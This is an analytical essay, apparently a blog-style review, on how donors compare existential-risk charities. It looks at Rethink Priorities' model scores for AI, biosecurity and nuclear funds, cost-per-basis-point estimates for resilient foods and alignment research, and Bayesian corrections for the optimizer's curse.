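The weight is 1% at the 99th percentile and zero from the 99.9th percentile up. The best 2.5% of outcomes together keep about 13% of their normal weight, and the worst outcomes keep their full weight.

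The last column of this table is for a donor who is undecided between the two profiles and averages their scores, weighted by the probability the donor assigns to each. It shows how much probability the risk-neutral profile needs for the average to be above zero.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score | Probability needed for a positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ | 4.4% |
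| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ | 4.5% |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ | 96% |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | Always positive |

A score can be negative even when the most likely outcome is harmless, although Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by saying that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. Suppose a fund has a 2% chance of gaining 100 units, a 1% chance of losing 60 and a 97% chance of changing nothing. Its expected value is 1.4 units. The sceptical profile removes most of the gain but none of the loss, which lowers the score to −0.54, even though the fund will most likely have no effect and is twice as likely to succeed as to do harm.

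If the same fund had a 5% chance of gaining 40 units, its expected gain would be unchanged. But half of the successes would fall below the 97.5th percentile and count in full, so the sceptical score would be +0.54. The profile therefore penalises projects whose chance of success is below about 2.5%, regardless of their expected gain. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have produced different results.

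The two scores also imply a minimum expected harm for each fund. The risk-neutral score is B − H, where B is the expected benefit and H is the expected harm. The sceptical profile can remove benefit but not harm. For the AI fund's score to fall as far as it does, B must be at least 2.8 × 10³¹ and H at least 2.7 × 10³¹, so harm cancels at least 96% of the benefit. The same calculation for Sentinel Bio gives a minimum of about 4%.

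In the transcribed 2023 defaults, a backfire was less than half as likely as a success and 30% as large, so the risk of harm cancelled about 13% of the AI megaproject's expected benefit.

Sentinel Bio's tenfold lead over the AI fund is fragile because the AI fund's score is a small difference between two huge numbers, its expected benefit (B) and its expected harm (H). Reducing the harm estimate by 38%, or by less if B and H are above their minimums, would bring the AI fund level with Sentinel Bio. Reducing the expected benefit by 5% would make the AI fund's score negative even for a risk-neutral donor.

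### What the three funds pay for

None of the three extinction funds supports only resilience work or only alignment research. Sentinel Bio works on biosecurity, which includes preventing pandemics as well as withstanding them. Longview's nuclear fund pays for policy work meant to make nuclear war less likely, whereas resilient foods would help only if prevention failed. The AI fund covers AI safety in general, and Rethink Priorities mentions lobbying for AI regulation among the work its model covers. It also warns that one bad action in policy can damage related efforts, and considers this concern most relevant to AI grantmakers.

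The high estimate of harm for the AI fund may therefore reflect political backfire more than harm from laboratory work. Technical research with little potential for harm would probably score differently. Likewise, Sentinel Bio's score doesn't carry over to resilient foods or respirators.

The scores imply that Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund each remove about ten times as much expected extinction risk per dollar as the AI fund, if the model values the future equally for all three, so that this value cancels. This ratio depends on how the modellers divide total extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities says that small changes in those shares can move large parts of the allocation. The shares also overlap, because some AI catastrophes would involve pandemics.

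Resilient foods might enter the model indirectly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was once ALLFED's main supporter and which Rethink Priorities intends to vet. But the fund has shifted towards AI safety, so donors might not learn much about resilience from its inclusion.

### Combining worldviews

Most people aren't certain of a single worldview, so the model has to combine several. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a donor with $10 million who puts 80% credence on the sceptical profile and 20% on the risk-neutral one. If the model splits the money between the worldviews in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If it averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

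Rethink Priorities attributes the second result to the sceptical scores being only around 10⁴, too small to matter. Only GiveWell's score is that small; the extinction funds' sceptical scores are also enormous in magnitude. Sentinel Bio wins because its average, 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, is still about 1.8 × 10³⁰. The AI fund's average is about −2.1 × 10³¹, so the sceptical view determines its result even under a method dominated by the largest scores.

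The AI fund receives nothing in any of the worked examples. In the example that splits $100 million among three groups of worldviews, animal welfare gets 40%, Sentinel Bio 27%, the nuclear fund 18% and GiveWell 15%.

Rethink Priorities uses 14 worldviews for its own allocation. Five of them, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects after 100 years. At launch, it averaged the results of nine methods of combining worldviews, and it has since cut the number to six. One is Nash bargaining, which models the split as a negotiated agreement between worldviews. The fund initially allocated 46% to animal welfare, according to a commenter on the launch post.

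### The discount for AI

Powerful AI could make food plans and other charitable work useless. The original design therefore cut the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk by a percentage equal to the worldview's probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. The March examples set this discount to zero.

By the launch in May, the default was 40%. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, wrote in the comments that this figure covered both extinction and the chance that AI would make present work pointless. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on choosing between causes, including some at AI companies, and then chose 40% using his own judgement. He hoped to replace it with a figure from a formal survey or a structured expert panel.

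A 40% discount would cut the average advantage in the survey version of the resilient-food model from 20-fold to 12-fold, the same effect as shortening 20 years of protection to 12. In the lifetime formula, that corresponds to a yearly chance of about 1 in 30 that AI ends the programme's usefulness. With the same yearly chance, the discount for a programme that would otherwise last 75 years should be 71%. A flat percentage is therefore too small a discount for long-lived work and too large for short-lived work. Davis suspected that separating the periods in which effects happen would matter more than getting the 40% exactly right.

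When a commenter argued for a higher discount, Davis replied that raising it to 90% doesn't give AI much more money. This is probably because, in the March scores, a 90% discount lowers Sentinel Bio's risk-neutral score from 1.12 × 10³¹ to 1.12 × 10³⁰, which is still slightly above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. Under the sceptical profile, the AI fund's score is negative however much the other funds are discounted. The discount also reduces total funding for extinction risks, because it applies to biological and nuclear work but doesn't make AI work any more attractive under sceptical worldviews.

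Davis accepted that biodefence might deserve a smaller discount than other causes, since protective equipment could also reduce AI risk. The current model allows for this by giving each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI. The multiplier is below 1 if AI makes the fund's work less useful and above 1 if AI makes it more useful, for instance by speeding up research. The model now handles extinction separately.

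On the March scores, a risk-neutral donor would prefer the AI fund only if its multiplier were more than about ten times Sentinel Bio's. If the model simply multiplies scores, a fund with a negative score under a sceptical worldview would score even lower when AI makes it more useful.

### From time discounts to wash-out and cluelessness

The March version gave each future period a single weight, which combined several reasons for caring less about that period. Someone might think that the effects fade, that nobody can predict them, or that people who don't exist yet matter less. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, acknowledged in the launch comments that the weights didn't separate the last two reasons well.

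The current version replaces them with two factors for each period. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade over time and for a future smaller than the model assumed. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that we may have only arbitrary guesses about whether the effects are good or bad. Both run from 0, which leaves a period out, to 1, which counts it in full.

The new factors make it clearer what a donor is sceptical about, but they do little to help the donor choose between biological and AI work. Within each worldview, the same factors apply to every fund, and nearly all the value of the extinction funds lies after year 500. A wash-out factor of 0.01 for that period therefore makes the scores of the biological and AI funds a hundred times smaller and leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio can change only if a worldview gives the distant future no weight, so that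 the funds are compared on the lives they save in the next century or so.

Rethink Priorities has also separated distrust of extreme estimates from dislike of risk. The March version treated upside scepticism as a risk profile, but a worldview now has a "skeptical profile" for simulations that seem too extreme to believe, and a risk profile that can penalise a chance of failure or harm. A donor may well want the first without the second. Someone who thinks a figure of 10³² years of life is probably a modelling error should correct the estimate, but that belief isn't a reason to count harm more heavily than benefit.

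### Objections from readers

A commenter asked if everything depended on whether the years beyond the first 500 get any weight. Duffy agreed that the model can be very sensitive to this, but said the range of worldviews reduces the effect. She also said the extinction estimates assume a dangerous period followed by a much safer one, an assumption Thorstad disputes. She called this assumption a weakness, since the risk might stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly, and said the team chose it partly because it is a common view in the field.

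Another reader wanted the model to include the effects of farming reforms on soil animals. Duffy answered that researchers have no accepted way to model those effects and don't know whether they are good or bad, whereas they have frameworks for extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good. But even if people agree on that, the model's March scores leave it nearly undecided whether the AI fund reduces extinction risk.

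The longest argument was about bias. One commenter thought the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which could affect the many judgements the model requires. Davis replied that no organisation in the effective altruism community is unbiased on the question, that the project's leader had a background in global health, and that critics should point to specific inputs they think are wrong. Published inputs do make bias easier to find, but outsiders can check a moral weight for chickens against their own views much more easily than they can check the chance that an AI grant causes extinction. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview, which runs two of the three extinction funds in the model, and says it evaluates them independently.

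Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* argues for spreading the money because even a little risk aversion counts against giving everything to AI. The March scores support this for the AI fund, whose score turns negative if a donor counts harm about 4% more heavily than benefit. For Sentinel Bio's score to turn negative, a donor might have to count harm up to 23 times as heavily as benefit, so the same argument is much weaker against biosecurity. The page also says that a detailed analysis of how the inputs affect the allocation is still to come. For a choice between AI and biological work, the inputs that most need testing are the probability and size of a backfire.

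## Why the estimates span orders of magnitude

Published figures for reducing existential risk by one basis point range from about $50,000 to more than $70 billion, a factor of more than a million. Part of that range reflects uncertainty about what the work achieves. The rest comes largely from lists that mix estimates of what the reduction costs with statements of what someone would pay for it.

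### Cost and willingness to pay

NunoSempere uses headphones to explain the difference between willingness to pay and cost. He once estimated that a good pair was worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, but he could buy an excellent pair for less than $500. In the same way, a basis point might be worth billions of dollars and cost a few million. A donor choosing between two projects needs to compare their costs. Willingness to pay only helps the donor decide whether either is worth funding.

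His own two thresholds are of this kind. For the lower one, he supposes that funders spend all the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, and eliminate the whole risk, which he puts at 7% to 30%. This gives a mean of about $5.4 million per basis point (the median is $4.2 million), and he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For the upper one, he imagines an emergency project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. This gives a median of about $3.2 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. If the available money doubled, the lower threshold would double too, even though the projects themselves had not changed.

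NunoSempere also lists other people's figures. In 2021, Linch Zhang gave $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants on offer. Zhang was comfortable funding work at the low end of that range and leaned against funding it at the high end. Another forum user gave $3.5 billion, which is 0.01% of 7 billion people at $5,000 per life saved. NunoSempere's own answer at the time was at least $70 billion, which the same calculation gives if the benefit recurs every year and the donor discounts the future at 5% a year.

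The $20 billion benchmark, from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, is harder to classify. It began as a deliberately conservative estimate of the cost of reducing risk by one basis point through research into faster responses to new pathogens. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. Readers misuse the figure when they treat it as either the value of a basis point or its going price.

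The figures for resilient foods and alignment research in the next table are converted from the 90% intervals that Denkenberger and colleagues published. The medians for both are calculated on the assumption that the results are lognormal.

| Figure | Kind | Range per basis point | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version, average dollar | Cost | $50,000 to $50 million | $1.6 million |
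| Resilient foods, expert version, average dollar | Cost | $125,000 to $3.3 million | $650,000 |
| Alignment research, next dollar after $3 billion | Cost | $10 million to $5 billion | $220 million |
| AI safety community so far, average dollar | Cost | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $27 million |
| AI megaproject, 2023 default | Illustrative cost | $133 million to $333 million | None given |
| Lower funding threshold | Willingness to pay | $1.5 million to $13 million | $5.4 million |
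| Zhang's range | Willingness to pay | $100 million to $1 billion | None given |
| Upper funding threshold | Willingness to pay | $400 million to $23 billion | $3 billion |
| Present lives at $5,000 each | Willingness to pay | None given | $3.5 billion |
| Cotra's benchmark | Cost used as a benchmark | None given | $20 billion |
| Present and future lives, discounted | Willingness to pay | None given | At least $70 billion |

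The willingness-to-pay figures differ by a factor of 13,000. The costs of AI work differ much less, from $27 million to $333 million, although the low figure comes from an average over past work and the high figure from a default that its makers told readers not to trust. Resilient foods still look far cheaper than alignment research, with medians 140 times apart in the survey version and 350 times apart in the expert version.

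A funder's threshold is about equal to the cost of the next project only if the funder has already paid for every project cheaper than the threshold. People sometimes assume the two are equal without checking. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, a commenter took the median of the thresholds he had collected, 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, and used it as an example of how much risk a dollar removes. That is $460 million per basis point, but it describes what funders said they would accept. They may have found projects that were much more cost-effective, or none that met the threshold.

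The thresholds aren't independent of each other either. NunoSempere mentions one unpublished set of estimates that was derived by working backwards from Zhang's range. Zhang later called his numbers off-the-cuff and worried that people would rely on them too heavily.

### A conversion error

NunoSempere also mistakenly understates one cost by a factor of about 83. He converts the 2023 model's AI megaproject, which reduces risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. The range in the table is $133 million to $333 million. His figures match dividing the cost by 5,000 basis points, as if the project removed 50 percentage points of risk. At $4 million per basis point, the project would pass his own test for enthusiastic funding, but $133 million is 25 times too expensive to pass.

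Even the corrected figure holds only if 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points. If it means 0.6% of a total existential risk of 16%, the project reduces the risk by only about 10 basis points, at a cost of $830 million to $2.1 billion per basis point.

### How wide inputs make a wide result

Multiplying uncertain inputs produces a result that is more uncertain than any of them. For lognormal inputs, the calculation is simple, because multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add:

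σ² of the result = sum of the σ² of the inputs

Each input's σ is again ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29, because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If five inputs each span a factor of ten, each has a σ of 0.70, and their product has a σ of 1.57 and spans a factor of about 170. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give a span of 100,000, which is too wide because five inputs rarely all take extreme values at once.

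NunoSempere's claim that multiplying many wide distributions will often produce a narrower one is true only if the result is compared with multiplying their extremes. In his estimate for the AI safety community, the widest input is the amount of risk the community has removed, which spans a factor of 200. The result spans a factor of about 700.

In Denkenberger and colleagues' alignment estimate, the 95th percentile is 500 times the 5th, which gives a total variance of 3.57 on a natural-log scale. About 55% of that variance comes from the share of bad scenarios that doubling the work would avert, which ranges from 0.1% to 10%. The size of the field contributes about 15%, the number of people each researcher draws in 9%, and the cost of a career 4%. The remaining 17% comes mostly from the probability of an AI catastrophe. Knowing that probability exactly would narrow the estimate much less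 than knowing the effect of doubling the work, although people argue about the probability far more.

The amount of risk the community has removed is also the main source of uncertainty in NunoSempere's estimate, where it accounts for about two thirds of the variance. Both models therefore depend mainly on how much alignment work reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Better data on salaries or headcounts would hardly narrow the estimates.

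The next table does the same for protection against nuclear war. It treats every input as lognormal, which is only approximately right for the chance of war and the survey answers.

| Input | Variance, survey version | Share | Variance, expert version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war per year | 3.1 | 45% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Long-term loss if it happens | 1.9 | 27% | 0.04 | 2% |
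| Share of the loss prevented | 1.1 | 15% | 0.24 | 9% |
| Years of protection | 0.49 | 7% | 0.24 | 9% |
| Cost of the programme | 0.37 | 5% | 0.49 | 18% |

For harvest shortfalls in the survey version, the long-term loss accounts for about two thirds of the variance because it ranges from 0.03% to 40%, a factor of over 1,300. This fits Denkenberger and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, which also ranks the chance of nuclear war as the most influential input in the expert version.

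An input can contribute a small share of the variance even if it is poorly known. In Sandberg's version, the loss from nuclear war contributes only 2% because he gave it a range of 5% to 10%. If he had entered 0.1% to 10%, it would have contributed more variance than any other input.

### An interval that is too narrow

The expert version's inputs imply a wider range than Denkenberger and colleagues published. The variances in the table add up to 2.7, which would make the 95th percentile about 230 times the 5th, but the published ratio is only 27. Harvest shortfalls can't explain the difference, since they supply about 1% of that version's value. But removing the uncertainty about the chance of war gives a ratio of almost exactly 27.

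The published range for the value of finishing the preparations a year sooner is also narrower than the inputs imply. In the expert version, it runs from 0.0038% to 0.02%, a factor of about 5. The inputs imply a factor of about 100 if the chance of war is uncertain, and 6 if it is known.

The likely cause is how the model handles time. Denkenberger and colleagues run it for a series of future years, each with its own distribution for the chance of war, and then average the runs. If the program draws each year's chance separately, high draws for some years cancel low draws for others, and the average has almost no uncertainty. In reality, the errors would mostly be in the same direction, because if experts overestimate the chance of war this year, they probably overestimate it for next year too.

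### The chance that one option beats the other

A reader can approximate Denkenberger and colleagues' confidence levels without running the model. If both results are lognormal and independent, then:

chance that resilience beats alignment research = Φ(ln(median of resilience ÷ median of alignment research) ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_A²))

In the survey version, the average dollar spent on resilient foods has a median benefit 141 times that of alignment research. The natural logarithm of 141 is 4.95, and the two σ values, 2.10 and 1.89, combine to 2.82. Dividing 4.95 by 2.82 gives z = 1.75. Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, is then about 96%, which is the chance that resilient foods do more good per dollar than alignment research.

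The published figure is 92%. For the 100 millionth dollar, the formula gives 88% and the paper 84%; for the next dollar, the formula gives over 99% and the paper 98%. The formula's percentages are slightly too high at each level, probably because the real distributions aren't exactly lognormal. They may also be too high because the survey interval, like the expert one, leaves out some of the uncertainty about war.

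In the expert version of the model, the published interval implies a confidence level of 99.7%, but the paper reports 97%. Calculating the median and spread from the inputs, with the chance of war treated as uncertain, also gives 97%. The paper's confidence level therefore seems to include uncertainty about the chance of war that the published interval omits.

Large changes in the assumptions move these probabilities surprisingly little. If alignment research were ten times as effective as the model estimates, the survey version's 96% probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective would fall to 83%. If it were 100 times as effective, the probability would fall to 55%. One standard deviation of the combined uncertainty is a factor of 17, so a tenfold improvement is a shift of less than one standard deviation.

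The model could contain a serious error even when it gives a confidence of 92%. That figure also doesn't measure the size of each win. A donor who maximises expected value could reasonably prefer an option that usually loses by a little and occasionally wins by a huge amount, provided they believe the estimates for those rare wins.

The formula assumes that the two results are independent. If AI arrives early, food plans have less time to be useful and there may be more AI risk to remove, which would make the correlation negative. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the results, the 96% falls to 92%. The correlation could also be positive, because anyone who overestimates what research money can achieve will probably do so for both causes. With a correlation of +0.5, the 96% rises to 99%.

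### Testing the result with pessimistic inputs

In their robustness test, Denkenberger and colleagues had to change three inputs to reverse the survey version's result. They lowered the chance of nuclear war to 0.0048% a year, the long-term loss from a harvest shortfall to 0.005%, and the share of the war's damage prevented to 3%. These changes reduced the cost-effectiveness ratio for the next dollar from 400 to 0.22.

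The expert version set the chance of war at 0.018%, the loss from a shortfall at 0.001% and the share prevented at 10%, for a programme that cost $100 million and lasted 30 years. Together, these five values reduced the advantage from 100 to 0.44.

This is good evidence that the next dollar for resilient foods would be well spent, but the test covers only the next dollar, where the advantage is largest. Multiplying the survey version's average inputs by hand reproduces the 0.22, so the same method can check higher levels of spending. For the average dollar, pessimistic inputs can eliminate the advantage. In the survey version, the low chance of war and the low loss from shortfalls together reduce it from 20 to 0.07. In the expert version, the low chance of war alone reduces it from 10 to about 0.4.

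The test also holds every alignment input fixed. If doubling the work averted 10% of the bad scenarios instead of 3%, and each new researcher eventually added five people instead of 2.3, alignment research would be about seven times as effective. Both values are within the published ranges, and together they would more than cancel the 6-fold advantage that the survey version gives food at the 100 millionth dollar, even with the food inputs unchanged.

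Three bad inputs are more likely to occur together if they are correlated, and they may well be. Someone who thinks people usually cope with crises, for example, might expect fewer wars, less lasting damage and less benefit from planning in advance. Three independent inputs would all fall below their 5th percentiles only once in 8,000 draws, but if each pair had a correlation of 0.5, this would happen about once in 200 draws.

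### Errors that both versions share

The survey and expert versions have the same structure and use the same alignment estimate, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is sound. Denkenberger and colleagues add that biases in the two halves won't cancel, because one half measures the effect of dollars and the other the effect of researchers. Rethink Priorities similarly warns that the results of its 2023 model will span too narrow a range if the modellers have chosen the wrong inputs or left some out.

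The share of damage that planning prevents depends on several steps. NunoSempere finds ALLFED hard to model because its effect in a crisis depends on whether decision-makers hear its advice and whether somebody else acts on it. A respondent who estimates this share as a single number has to account for both, but readers can't tell from the number whether the respondent did.

A reader can add a rough allowance for errors like these. If each half of the model is 90% likely to be within a factor of ten of the true value, the survey version's 96% falls to 92%. If each is 90% likely to be within a factor of 100, it falls to 85%. Errors that are equally likely to favour either side pull the result towards 50% but can't push it below. To reverse the ranking, a reader needs a reason to think the model is biased towards resilient foods by a large factor.

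The choice of experts could bias the estimates. Sandberg's 90% interval for the long-term loss from a harvest shortfall is 0.001% to 0.1%, and the survey's is 0.03% to 40%, so the two barely overlap. Giving them equal weight produces a variance of about 8.9 for this input, compared with 4.8 in the version that uses the survey and 2.0 in the version that uses Sandberg's estimate. Neither version includes this disagreement, because each relies only on its own experts.

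Denkenberger and colleagues suggest the Delphi method for future surveys, as does NunoSempere. Participants write down their estimates and reasons, read everyone else's, and revise their own. This could show whether people who gave 40% and people who gave 0.03% were imagining the same event. It would do less to test beliefs that the whole group shares, so the organisers would also need to invite people outside the small community that studies existential risk, such as historians of famine and officials who have managed food emergencies.

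## Correcting for overestimated winners

A donor who compares uncertain estimates and funds the project with the highest one should expect that project to fall short of its estimate. A project can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated how large it can be.

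Suppose three projects would each save 100 lives, and analysts estimate each one with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 20 lives. Their estimates might be 88, 104 and 126. A donor who funds the third project expects to save 126 lives but saves 100. Over many repetitions, the highest estimate would average 117, which is 17 lives, or 0.85 standard deviations, too high, even though the estimates for each project are right on average. With ten such projects, the highest estimate would average 131.

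The curse also affects donors who pick the right project. If three projects' true values are two standard deviations apart, the donor picks the best one 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the 0.05 in their original paper after finding an error in their simulation.

Errors in existential-risk models are far larger. In the survey version of the resilient-food model, one standard deviation is a factor of about 8. If ten equally good projects had independent errors of that size, the top-ranked project would typically look 25 times as cost-effective as it was. If resilient foods and alignment research were equally cost-effective, errors of the published size would produce a gap of 140-fold or more about 8% of the time.

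### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to decide in advance what values are plausible (the prior), then treat each estimate as evidence that shifts this expectation. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the corrected value stays to the prior. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, he co-wrote a paper with much the same Bayesian approach, published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

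For lognormal quantities, let σ0 be the spread of the prior and σ the spread of the estimate's error, both measured in natural logarithms:

weight on the estimate = σ0² ÷ (σ0² + σ²)

ln(corrected median) = weight × ln(estimated median) + (1 − weight) × ln(prior median)

Purely as an illustration, the prior for both resilient foods and alignment research could have a median of 10⁻¹² per dollar, or $100 million per basis point, with σ0 = 1. Nine in ten projects would then be within a factor of about 5 of that median.

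The intervals that Denkenberger and colleagues published imply a σ of 2.10 for the average dollar spent on resilience in the survey version, so the estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2.10²), or 0.185. Its median falls from 63 times the prior median to about 2.2 times (63 to the power of 0.185). Alignment research has a σ of 1.89 and a weight of 0.22, and its median rises from 0.45 to 0.84 times the prior median. The gap between the two shrinks from about 140-fold to 2.6-fold.

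The next table repeats the calculation with other priors and with the expert version, whose interval is narrower. Costs are medians per basis point.

| Spread of the prior (σ0) | Resilient foods, survey | Resilient foods, expert | Alignment research | Gap, survey | Gap, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (a quarter of an order of magnitude) | $75 million | $28 million | $107 million | 1.4 | 3.8 |
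| 1 | $46 million | $8 million | $119 million | 2.6 | 15 |
| 2.3 (one order of magnitude) | $10 million | $1.4 million | $162 million | 16 | 113 |
| 4.6 (two orders of magnitude) | $3.2 million | $810,000 | $199 million | 62 | 250 |
| No correction | $1.6 million | $650,000 | $220 million | 140 | 350 |

Resilient foods stay ahead in every row, but the size of their lead depends more on the prior than on the version of the model. In the survey version, the chance that resilient foods are more cost-effective also falls from 96% to 77% when σ0 is 1.

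The expert version does better because the formula gives more weight to estimates with narrow intervals. Using the variance of 2.7 implied by the model's inputs, while keeping the same median, reduces the 15-fold gap to about 5-fold.

The surveys of risk researchers that Clatterbuck cites provide some basis for a prior. If their range of 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars is a 90% interval, the prior median is $1 billion per basis point and σ0 is 1.4. With this prior, resilient foods are about 4 times as cost-effective as alignment research in the survey version and 77 times as cost-effective in the expert version. In the survey version, a basis point costs about $140 million through resilient foods and nearly $600 million through alignment research. This prior comes from the same small community as many of the inputs, so it can't correct a mistake the whole community makes.

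A prior also has to apply to a particular kind of spending, such as the average dollar or the next one. In the survey version, the next dollar for resilient foods does 20 times as much good as the average dollar. Correcting the average first, with a σ0 of 1, and then multiplying by 20 gives the next dollar a 51-fold advantage over alignment research. Correcting the estimate for the next dollar directly gives a 4.5-fold advantage. The more confident someone is that the first dollars in a neglected field do far more good than later ones, the closer they should be to the larger figure.

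### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (GiveWell, 2011), by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, responds to people who multiply rough guesses together and give to the charity with the highest result. Some of them argued that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

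Karnofsky objects that this method gives no credit for good evidence. Someone following it would walk past a drowning child rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if their wild guess was that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives. The method also gives charities a reason to withhold their results, since details might lower an impressive theoretical estimate.

The website BeerAdvocate handles a similar problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5 at the time. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Karnofsky wants donors to do the same with charities, and he asked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to work out the mathematics.

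In one version of the result, a big enough claim counts for less than a small one. Suppose the value of an action has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is:

X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 after correction, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Karnofsky uses this correction to reject "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens an unimaginably large harm.

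This result doesn't apply to the resilient-food comparison. It assumes that the values themselves, rather than their logarithms, follow a bell curve, and that the error grows with the claimed value. On a logarithmic scale with a fixed σ, a higher estimate always gives a higher corrected value. Shrinkage is therefore a reason to expect much less from resilient foods than their estimate suggests, but not to rank them lower because that estimate is high.

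Karnofsky also criticises people who multiply an optimistic estimate by 10% or 20% and consider that cautious, because the right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. But he doubts that donors can usually do the calculation properly. He prefers to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it, and he gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Amodei took a similar view in the comments, where he said expected value could be the right goal in principle but explicit calculations of it were usually misleading in practice.

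### Whose prior, and which outliers

Toby Ord replied to Karnofsky that donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value, provided they calculate it correctly. He agreed that estimates need adjusting, just as someone who scores 150 on an IQ test will probably score lower next time. But he objected to using a lognormal distribution. Some health programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost, so the distribution fails at both ends, including the top end, where donors look for the best project.

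If the prior's tails are too thin, the correction dismisses real outliers. With σ0 = 1, a project 63 times better than the median should occur about once in 60,000 projects, so the formula treats the survey's estimate for resilient foods as almost certainly a mistake. With a σ0 of one order of magnitude, about one project in 28 would be that good. Such projects are likely to be found in fields that almost nobody has funded, but a few enthusiasts supply most of the estimates in those fields.

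Another commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the prior mattered in GiveWell's dispute with the charity evaluator Giving What We Can. Both were considering a published estimate that treating parasitic worms saves a life for roughly $100. Barry assumed that the estimate described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, as he took GiveWell to believe, a typical one saves a life for $4,500. If they span only one order, which he took to be the other group's view, the figure is $260. The two spreads correspond to σ0 values of 2.3 and 0.58. In the resilient-food table, the survey gap is 16-fold at the first value and 1.4-fold at the second.

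The strongest critic of a formula-based remedy is Christian Smith, who was once mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), Smith answers that it works only for people who have many past estimates and accurate measurements of the outcomes. A "wrong-way reduction", a term he takes from David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has.

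Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this kind at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods. A company that runs many experiments can learn how much true effects vary and check its corrections against later results. Nobody can do that for existential risk, because no funder has ever observed how many basis points of risk a grant removed.

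Smith also rejects the usual ways of making up a prior. He argues that treating every possibility as equally likely makes ignorance look like knowledge, and that gut feelings can be useful but aren't probability distributions. To illustrate, he tries to estimate the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, changes it to 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

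He is right that nobody can validate a σ0 of 1 for this comparison. But a donor who refuses to choose a prior and uses the published figures unadjusted is acting as if σ0 were infinite, which is even harder to defend. Donors can use the formula to find out which priors would change their decision, even if they can't use it to identify the right one.

This method may also correct the estimates twice. The formula treats a published interval as measurement error, but experts who supply inputs may already have allowed for their general scepticism. Denkenberger and colleagues explicitly adjust the probability of nuclear war for the decades without one. To the extent that the inputs already include a prior, the table shrinks the estimates too much. Errors in the model's structure that the intervals omit have the opposite effect, because they call for more shrinkage. If each half of the model also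 has a 10% chance of being wrong by more than a factor of ten, the gaps at σ0 = 1 fall to 2-fold in the survey version and 4-fold in the expert version.

Smith's alternatives are to use several models, fund work whose results people can observe soon, learn more about the subject, and prepare society for problems that nobody can predict. The last is close to an argument for resilience spending that needs no cost-effectiveness estimate. It supports general preparations, such as emergency communications, more than it supports a plan for one specific disaster.

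### What happens to long-range forecasts

Forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead, so a Bayesian should shrink longer-range forecasts more toward the prior. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard tries to measure how quickly forecasts get worse. He took eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, that had long-term results. He used a statistical method to predict those results from earlier data, 1 to 20 years ahead, and compared the predictions with what happened.

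The predictions were slightly too pessimistic on average, so he corrected for that first. Because some outcomes are easier to predict, he then compared predictions of the same outcome made different numbers of years ahead. The variance of the error grew by only 0.0009 a year, in units where the outcome's standard deviation is 1. The 95% interval, −0.0013 to 0.0031, includes zero growth.

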